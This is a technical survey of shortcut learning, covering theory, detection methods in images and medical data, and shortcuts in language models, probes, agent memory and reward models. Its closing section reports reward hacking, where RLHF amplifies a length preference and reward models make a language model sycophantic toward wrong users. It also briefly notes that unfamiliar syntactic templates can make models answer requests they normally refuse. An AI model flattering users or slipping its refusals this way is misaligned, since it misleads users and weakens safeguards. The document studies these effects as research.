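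They argue that training favours the shortcut when it leaves the model less to memorise. On Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background must memorise 240 images. If the birds' visible features identified the class in only 90% of cases, a model that relied on them would have to memorise about 480. Among models that fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find one with small weights, and each memorised image adds to the size of the weights. The researchers prove a version of this for a linear model. If the model relies on the spurious feature, the squared size of its weights needs to grow only with the number of exceptions. If it relies on a noisy core feature, the squared size grows with the total number of examples. The shortcut therefore needs smaller weights when exceptions are rare and the core feature is noisy.

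Giving every group equal total weight in the loss is a common way of protecting rare groups, but in experiments with this method, larger models had higher worst-group error. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% when predicting hair colour, and the largest ones had more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best model large enough to fit every training image had 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew.

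Small models cannot memorise, so the extra weight on the exceptions forces them to use the core feature. Without that weight, worst-group error was high at every model size. Memorisation therefore explains why reweighting fails in large models better than it explains why plain training learns the shortcut. The theorem also applies only when at least 99.95% of the examples fit the shortcut, although the simulations showed the same effect at 90%, with a core feature much noisier than the spurious one. With balanced groups, larger models did better on the worst group too.

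### Shortcuts in easy tasks

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, objected that existing explanations depended on the core feature being complex or noisy. They studied tasks in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly with a linear boundary, while the spurious feature is right only most of the time. Models still relied on the spurious feature, and the researchers traced this to two kinds of skew in the data.

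The geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier, the linear model with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this classifier if it runs long enough on data that a straight boundary can separate. Suppose each bird has a score for how clearly it belongs to its class. The least clear of the thousands of birds on matching backgrounds scores 0.1, and the least clear of the few on mismatched backgrounds scores 1. A classifier that used only the bird would need a weight of 10 to give the bird that scores 0.1 a margin of 1.

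Now let the classifier also use the background, which counts +1 if it matches the bird and −1 if it doesn't. A weight of 1.82 on the bird and 0.82 on the background gives both of the least clear birds a margin of 1:

1.82 × 0.1 + 0.82 ≈ 1 and 1.82 × 1 − 0.82 = 1.

The combined size of these weights is about 2, compared with 10 when using the bird alone, so this is the max-margin classifier even though the bird would have sufficed. If the least clear bird from the matching group later appears on the wrong background, its margin is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, so it is misclassified.

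Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, where r is the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions from the core feature alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the data that way. In the example r is 0.1, so the bounds are 0.37 and 9. When r is near 1, the upper bound is near zero, so the weight must be small. When exceptions are very rare, r is close to 0 and the weight is close to 1 or larger. The argument relies on bigger datasets needing bigger weights, which the researchers observed in two image datasets. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the difficult cases, but they do not prove it.

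The statistical skew appears even when the geometry is harmless, because real training stops after a finite time. If a share p of the examples fits the shortcut, the first steps increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps reduce its influence relative to the core feature very slowly, roughly as 1/ln t after t steps. The relative influence that remains after 1,000 steps would not halve until about step 1,000,000.

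To separate this effect from the geometric one, the researchers took a balanced set of images and duplicated the majority until it outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies add no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature, both in a digit task and in one with small colour photographs.

### Underspecification

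In all of these accounts, training finds the shortcut systematically. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, draw attention to the role of chance. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. For example, on data distributed like the Waterbirds training set, a model that classifies by the bird and misses 5% of each group has the same average accuracy as one that classifies by the background, but its worst-group accuracy is 95% instead of 0%.

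D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights. They did this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The models scored equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently in stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. Models that differed only in the seed could rely on different shortcuts.

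The researchers contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, where the most accurate model for the recorded data must use a spurious association. The pneumonia records are an example, because asthma was associated with survival under the usual care. Every well-trained model would then have the same fault, and removing it would reduce accuracy on the recorded data. In an underspecified problem, the faults vary from run to run, and a model without them may score just as well on the ordinary test.

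### Where the explanations conflict

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who study these failures under different names mostly cite their own communities. Some of the disagreement in this research comes only from different set-ups. Shah and colleagues found networks that always used the simplest feature, while D'Amour and colleagues found networks whose shortcuts changed with the random seed. Both findings can hold if training favours easy features in general and the seed determines which one a network uses when several are about equally easy. The datasets of Shah and colleagues usually had one clearly simplest feature, so the seed could make little difference.

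Explanations differ more substantially over what a shortcut requires. Simplicity bias requires a spurious feature that is easier to learn, and the memorisation argument requires a noisy core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues produced shortcuts without either condition, so neither can be the whole explanation. They conclude that no single mechanism accounts for the failures even in the simplest tasks. Their experiment with duplicated images supports this, because it changed the course of training without changing the max-margin solution. They also expect further mechanisms in deep networks and harder tasks, where their proofs do not apply.

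The explanations also differ on whether longer training helps. It did on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% after one pass through the training data to 60.0% after 300. That fits the 2026 evidence that a network can learn the core feature late and still keep the shortcut. The remaining 40% error also fits the memorisation account, because by then the network had fitted every training image and had little left to learn from.

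### Larger and pretrained models

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before the task at hand. It gives the model useful features for both birds and backgrounds, but it does not determine which of them the final classifier will use. The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on the worst group was pretrained.

Fazla and Hashemi also looked at CLIP, a model pretrained on a far larger collection of images and captions. They show pairs of Waterbirds images that CLIP represents as very similar because the backgrounds match, even though the birds look quite different. This is evidence that the background can still dominate a model's representation of an image after broad pretraining. But the pairs are selected examples, and the comparison doesn't measure how accurately a classifier built on CLIP would recognise birds.

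The evidence on model size comes from the 2020 experiments. The CelebA networks in those experiments shared a ten-layer design and differed only in width, and the larger ones did worse when the researchers reweighted the groups. The 2026 work on Waterbirds by Gourabathina and colleagues and by Fazla and Hashemi still used a ResNet-50, so we cannot tell from their results whether the same harm occurs in much larger models.

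## How shortcuts are detected in images and medical data

An ordinary test can miss a shortcut, so an auditor needs other evidence. The auditor can look at which parts of an image influenced the decision, test the model at another hospital, edit the image, or break the results down by type of case. Researchers have caught shortcuts with each of these methods, but each can also miss them.

### Heatmaps and their clustering

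An attribution map, usually drawn as a heatmap, gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, computed these numbers by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and works backwards through the model. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

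R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, it passes back relevances of 4 and 2 to them. The total relevance stays the same at every step, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the output score.

Researchers compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a pretrained deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse", "car" and "train". On a horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs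 had such a tag.

Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. The clustering links each map to those most like it and computes numbers called eigenvalues from the resulting network. A large jump between successive eigenvalues indicates that the maps fall into clearly separate groups. A person then judges whether each of the few groups reflects a sensible way to recognise the object.

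SpRAy found that the older classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright photographs, by the tag in wide photographs, and by wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The hurdles show why the last step needs a person. They are not part of a horse, but they would be relevant if the task were to find pictures of showjumping.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed to recognise horses without one. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the shortcut.

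Someone still has to choose which classes to examine. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automates part of that choice by ranking classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separate into groups. But a shortcut doesn't always produce a distinct group. Delzer and Bender, who used SpRAy to label groups of images before correcting a model, report that the method struggles with complex features and very rare groups.

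### Testing at another hospital

The most direct way to check whether a pattern holds at another site is to test the model there. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

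They trained networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, and tested them on images from patients held out of training and on all the Indiana images. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
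|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model scored 0.931 on the pooled data from NIH and Mount Sinai, and a developer with only those data would probably report that figure, but it scored 0.815 at Indiana. Within either NIH or Mount Sinai, it did about as well as a model trained on that hospital alone, so most of its apparent advantage came from comparing patients across the two hospitals. Most of the pooled images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most of those without it came from NIH, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. Scoring each hospital separately would have revealed this without data from a third site.

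The shortcut requires the network to identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it named the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also identified it. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

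The hospitals also differed in other ways, so these comparisons do not show whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score. To test this, the researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When they raised the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and lowered it to 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana.

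A model can learn shortcuts even when it is trained and tested at a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rates in the two groups were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively. The researchers noticed only when they looked at the images afterwards that the emergency department's system stored its X-rays with inverted colours.

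The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals also came from labelling, since Mount Sinai's labels counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Testing at a second hospital also cannot reveal a shortcut that works there too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

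Models for COVID-19 had similar problems, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in a 2020 preprint, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. However, a drop in performance does not by itself prove that a model used a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 X-ray model whose AUC was 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset, which came from the same institution but covered a longer period of the pandemic. Changes in the patients, the disease or the equipment could all contribute to such a drop, and the two scores alone are not enough to show which did.

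### Changing one feature

An auditor can identify the feature responsible by changing it and holding the rest of the image fixed. This is called a counterfactual edit, and it tests a model much as Pfungst's blinders tested the horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to check the source tag. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier's support for "horse" weakened significantly, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". They also changed the padding to check the aeroplane shortcut, and the deep network's output changed strongly.

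Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this kind of edit into a number. Suppose a hospital tag accompanies the label "pre-puberty" in a set of hand X-rays. The auditor takes images that have no tag and that the model assigns to some other class, adds the tag, and counts how many the model now assigns to "pre-puberty". In symbols, for an artefact c and its class j, the spurious score is

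P( prediction with c added = j | prediction without c ≠ j ).

If the model's prediction changes to "pre-puberty" for 900 of 1,000 such images, the score is 0.9. In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on the artefact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every artefact and class they tested.

Changing a patient's age or sex in an image is harder than adding or removing a tag. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) cites work on brain MRI that used a generative model to produce versions of a scan with different patient demographics. The result is only as reliable as the generative model. Ageing also changes the brain itself, so making a patient look older could alter features that a diagnosis should use, which would make a changed prediction hard to interpret.

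An auditor who has no particular feature in mind can search for one. Delzer and Bender describe counterfactual explainers, which look for the smallest change to an image that reverses the model's decision. If the smallest change that turns "ill" into "healthy" erases a mark in the corner, the mark may be a shortcut. Another option is to remove each part of the image in turn. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this for networks that divide an image into patches called tokens. They remove one token at a time and measure how much the model relies on tokens outside the object. In large experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found that models with the same design could differ substantially in their use of spurious cues, depending on how developers had trained them. Removing one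 token works well for testing a local cue such as a tag, but less well for a cue that runs through the whole image, because the remaining tokens still carry it.

### Accuracy within parts of the data

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a failure that the average hides, but only in a group that somebody has listed.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search for a failing group without a list. Earlier studies had found that models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually more accurate on data from new settings too. Researchers often took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that the pattern came partly from averaging over very different cases.

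A small example shows how an average could mislead here. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A at the hospital that supplied the training data, and a second hospital tests both on 1,000 patients:

| Patients at the second hospital | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 750 of one type | 600 (80%) | 570 (76%) |
| 250 of another type | 100 (40%) | 200 (80%) |
| All 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 770 (77%) |

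Model B is better on average at both hospitals, but worse for three quarters of the patients at the second.

The search method, OODSelect, starts with a large collection of models and records which images from the new setting each one classifies correctly. It then looks for a subset of a chosen size in which accuracy on the original data has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on the subset. In symbols, it chooses s to minimise

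corr( acc_ID, acc_OOD(s) ), with the size of s fixed,

where acc_ID lists the models' accuracies on data like their training data and acc_OOD(s) lists their accuracies on the subset s of new images. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

Researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. The correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86 across all the test images, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 (77% of the total). A similar reversal appeared in wildlife photographs from camera traps, where the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 in a subset of 1,000 images. That subset included partly hidden bobcats and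 infrared pictures, while the remaining images looked more like the training data.

The reversal from a positive to a negative correlation is unlikely to result from a lucky choice of subset or from the subset simply containing the hardest images. To guard against luck, the researchers chose the subset using some models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed a weak correlation rather than a negative one.

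They do not identify the shortcut, though. The researchers report that models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged heart or central chest. But in the X-ray data, 68% of the images in the subset had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full set, so the subset is far from a clearly defined clinical group.

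Accounts of the result can also overstate it. In Jarvis's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT, study co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the largest subsets in which Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.3 or lower. In such a subset, models that score higher on the original data tend to score lower on it, but the best model isn't necessarily the worst there. The size of the subset also varied greatly between datasets, and in one collection of drawings and photographs it was only 6% of the images from the new setting.

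### Planted correlations

Real data rarely come with a list of their spurious correlations, so it is hard to know whether an audit has missed any. Researchers can address this by planting a correlation themselves. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpurBreast*, using breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients and mostly leaving the images unaltered. Each scan consists of about 250 slices, some of which contain the tumour. In one training set, all the slices with a tumour came from patients scanned with a 1.5-tesla magnet, and all those without one came from patients scanned at 3 tesla. The researchers built other sets in the same way around ethnicity, menopause and type of surgery, and another by turning some images upside down. For testing, they set aside 150 randomly chosen patients.

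They trained two standard types of network, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on each set. The validation data contained the planted correlation too, and the test data did not:

| Planted feature | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet strength | 99% and 99% | 52% and 55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% and 100% | 52% and 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% and 81% | 72% and 71% |
| Menopause | 85% and 71% | 71% and 69% |
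| Type of surgery | 70% and 75% | 74% and 77% |
| None (400 training patients) | 75% and 76% | 77% and 81% |

When magnet strength was the shortcut, validation results were almost perfect, but test results were close to guessing. Ten repetitions with different random patients gave the same pattern for both magnet strength and orientation. People cannot tell the two magnets apart by looking at the slices, so visual inspection would not have caught the magnet-strength shortcut.

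The planted feature matched the label perfectly in each training set, but type of surgery had little effect, presumably because the networks could not easily extract it from the images. The experiment cannot show how often hospital models rely on magnet strength, because magnet strength rarely matches the diagnosis so closely in ordinary datasets.

### Models trained without labels

Shortcuts also occur in unsupervised learning, where a model learns structure from unlabeled data. Developers often build several classifiers on top of one such model, so a fault in it can spread to all of them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used LRP-based explanation methods and found these shortcuts to be widespread.

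*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found shortcuts in models that learn what normal data look like and flag anything unusual. Such a model may correctly flag a damaged item, but because of something other than the damage. The researchers measured this by comparing heatmaps with pixel-by-pixel annotations of the relevant areas. Every model they studied was sometimes right for the wrong reason, and each had its own pattern of mistakes. Combining the models reduced the problem, presumably because their mistakes differed.

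### When the auditor does not suspect the artefact

Heatmaps are easy to read when the auditor already knows about the source tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps also help an auditor who doesn't know what the network relies on. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed with the spurious score that the networks did.

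They compared heatmaps using a similarity score, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. For the hand X-rays with a tag, four heatmap methods gave these results:

- On tagged images, the maps of a network that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.
- On untagged images, the maps of that network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.75 to those of a normal network.
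- On tagged images, the maps of a normal network had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map of the tag.

The methods found a known tag reasonably well, but they also highlighted it when the network was not using it. An auditor who trusted the maps could therefore reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably showed when a network was using the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

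On untagged images, the similarity between the two networks' maps was below 0.4 for three of the four methods, so the maps did differ. But an auditor usually has no normal model to compare with the suspect one, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

In a separate study, 200 people rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw heatmaps, others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and others saw scores for how strongly the model responded to human-defined concepts such as "tag". A control group saw only the predictions.

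Without a warning, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 in the control group and 3 in each group that saw explanations. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, only the group that saw concept scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. The group that saw influential training images also gave normal models a 3, so its lower rating of the faulty model was not evidence that people had noticed the fault.

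*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic answer, that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. A good score would mean that an explanation contains the necessary information, but a person would still have to notice it.

The aeroplane padding is a better reply because SpRAy found it when nobody suspected it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SpRAy, and in their comparison on untagged images they assumed that the auditor has no examples of the artefact. An auditor with access to the training images usually has examples without knowing what is wrong with them, and clustering can group them. Still, one success does not show how many other shortcuts SpRAy would miss. Magnet strength would be hard to detect because it affects the whole slice, and a heatmap shows only where the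 model responded.

### What an auditor needs beforehand

Adebayo and colleagues advise using heatmaps to confirm a suspicion about a visible artefact. The auditor should compute them on images that contain the artefact and for the class that goes with it. The other methods have requirements of their own:

| Method | What the auditor needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Single heatmaps | A suspected visible artefact, the class it goes with, and images that contain it |
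| SpRAy | Many images that contain the artefact, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a bad group; no prior suspicion |
| Test at another site | Labelled data from a site where the shortcut fails; no knowledge of the shortcut |
| Counterfactual edit | A suspected feature, and a way to change it without changing anything else |
| Subgroup results | Labelled data and a list of the relevant groups |
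| OODSelect | Labelled data from the new setting and hundreds or thousands of trained models; no list of groups |
| Planted correlation | A record of the feature for each case, and enough cases to build a biased training set |

Methods that work without a suspected shortcut usually leave the cause unclear, so auditors can follow them with editing the input, which can establish the cause once someone has guessed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they found the padding with SpRAy and then changed it to confirm that the network relied on it.

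## Shortcuts in language models, reward models and agents

A shortcut in text can be a single word, the length of an answer, or the order of nouns and verbs. Language models are trained on huge collections of text and then used for many tasks, so an auditor often has no fixed list of labels to check for correlations. The first clear evidence of shortcuts in text came from a simpler case, classifiers trained for one task.

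### Words that give the answer away

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For the MNLI benchmark, crowd workers read each premise and wrote a hypothesis of each kind. An easy way to write a contradiction is to add a negation, and in MNLI the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with the label "contradiction". If a third of the hypotheses without the word are contradictions, about 59% of those with it are. A model that reads only the hypothesis can therefore do better than chance.

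HANS, a 2019 test set, targets a different cue, word overlap. In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it, but HANS includes many pairs where it doesn't. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI. BERT got roughly 84% of new MNLI pairs right but only 52.4% of HANS pairs, where guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS.

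An odds ratio shows that a cue is in the data, but not that a model uses it. The UNMASK method checks both. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK runs these functions on the training set and keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between each example's two sentences, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

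The method selected ten patterns in MNLI, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", although its odds ratio was 10.01.

Film reviews served as a control. Many words in them predict whether a review is positive because reviewers use those words to express their opinion. When GPT-4o removed any of the 13 testable patterns and kept the opinion, BERT's predictions did not change. This check used only one training run per dataset.

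In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 6 did not keep the correct label, and an edit can change other properties of the text along with the pattern. When several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. The method also can't find shortcuts that nobody can write as a true-or-false test, such as a vague difference in style.

### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

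*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines a less visible cue, the syntactic template. A template is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions often share one template, a model could learn to answer from the template and the name in it, whatever the other words mean.

To test this, they trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples made from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own template. They then varied the wording in five ways and used each version both with the template's usual kind of fact and with a kind from another subject. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, with a simple question to illustrate each variation:

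| Wording | Illustration | Usual subject | Another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

The antonym row is the best evidence that structure can override meaning, because the model gave the trained answer as often when the wording had lost its original meaning as when it had kept it. The random-word row is evidence against this. Shaib and colleagues open with an example of a model that still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in this experiment random words usually stopped the model from giving the trained answer.

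The design also made structure unusually informative. The researchers kept the wording neutral, as in "X has an association with Y", so apart from X itself, the template was the main clue to which kind of fact the model should supply. The experiment shows that language models can learn this shortcut, but not how often they learn it from ordinary text.

For finished models, the researchers used FlanV2, a public collection of instructions built from fixed templates. Because they couldn't see which templates each model had trained on, they counted a template as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% with familiar templates and 36% with unfamiliar ones, and OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

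Sorting templates this way makes some gap likely whatever its cause, since a template that failed in its original wording will probably fail with synonyms too. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. They also found that an unrelated template could sometimes make a model answer a request it would normally refuse.

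### Probes that read the wrong feature

Researchers often fit a linear probe, a simple weighted-sum classifier, to a network's internal representation (the list of numbers it computes for each input). They use probes to adapt a model to a new task with little computation or to find out what information it holds. An accurate probe can still be misleading, since one that seems to detect contradiction might only detect the word "never".

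*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) traces part of this problem to the scale of the features. Probes tend towards the max-margin classifier, which minimises the sum of squared weights, so they favour features that need only small weights. Suppose a spurious feature takes the values +5 and −5, and a core feature takes +1 and −1. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 0.2 on the spurious feature or a weight of 1 on the core feature. The squared weight is therefore 25 times smaller for the spurious feature (0.04 compared with 1). In general, the squared weight needed to reach a given margin using one direction in the representation is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the variance of the data in that direction.

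Whitening the representation before fitting the probe gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between directions. Features then gain no advantage from their scale. The researcher doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, or even to know that one exists. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also helped significantly on the CelebA photographs.

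On MultiNLI (MNLI), whitening shifted the probe to features with lower variance but did not significantly change its worst-group accuracy. Whitening helps only if the spurious features are the ones with high variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature in BERT's representation, and that a classifier may need it for the task anyway.

### Associations in an agent's memory

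An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by searching an online shop. Many agents store records of past work in a memory and retrieve those that resemble the current task, so they can retrieve a misleading record as easily as a useful one.

*The Trap of Trajectory* measures this on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. To build the benchmark, the researchers split recorded sessions into steps, each ending when the agent reads from or writes to memory. They then used a statistical algorithm to draw a causal graph of the events, with fixed constraints (for example, a later event cannot cause an earlier one). They collected pairs of variables that were correlated even though the graph showed no chain of causes from one to the other. They sorted these pairs by whether the correlation came from a recorded confounder, an unrecorded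 confounder, or selection of what enters memory.

Each pair then had to pass two checks. In a household example of the first check, visiting the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success overall, but only 0.03 among tasks of the same type. This is because tasks that involve cooling something both send the agent to the fridge and tend to succeed. The second check edited or replayed sessions to see whether the correlation disappeared when the suspected confounder was held fixed. Cases with an unrecorded confounder are less certain because they relied on a measured stand-in. A total of 21,972 pairs passed, almost half of them from online shopping.

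The researchers planted these correlations in the agents' memories and asked questions that invited the mistake, such as whether a task would succeed given that the agent had visited the fridge first. They tested four memory systems with three language models. With one of these models, on household tasks, the memory system A-Mem raised ordinary accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%. But the share of spurious reasoning rose too:

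| Origin of the correlation | No memory | With A-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded confounder | 10.6% | 39.5% |
| Unrecorded confounder | 7.3% | 61.8% |
| Selection | 15.8% | 33.2% |

Some of this increase follows from the design, because the misleading records were only in the memory and an agent without memory never saw them. The benchmark therefore measures how agents react to such records more than how common the records are in ordinary use. An agent also stores its own later actions, so a mistake can add to the evidence for repeating it.

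The paper's remedy, CAMEL, works on the numerical representation of each record. When the agent stores a record, CAMEL subtracts the average representation of records from the same step, which removes what they share because of the situation. When the agent retrieves records, it ranks highest those whose relevance depends least on such shared context. With Llama-4-Maverick and a memory system called G-Memory, CAMEL raised accuracy on household tasks from 83.4% to 91.0%. Spurious reasoning from unrecorded confounders fell from 57.6% to 38.3%, which is still high.

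### How a reward model magnifies a small preference

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person's choice between two answers is a proxy label for quality, and it can also depend on length, tidy formatting or agreement with the person's own opinion.

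Suppose two answers are equally good, and people choose the longer one 55% of the time. To match those choices, the reward model must score the longer answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original language model. Under this penalty, the best strategy is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward score, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.05 and both answers were equally likely at first, the longer one becomes about 55 times as likely as the shorter one. The language model then gives the longer answer 98% of the time, although people chose it only 55% of the time.

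*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a reward model can also learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views. The language model then becomes sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users even when they are wrong. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) traces this behavior back to spurious correlations in the preference data.

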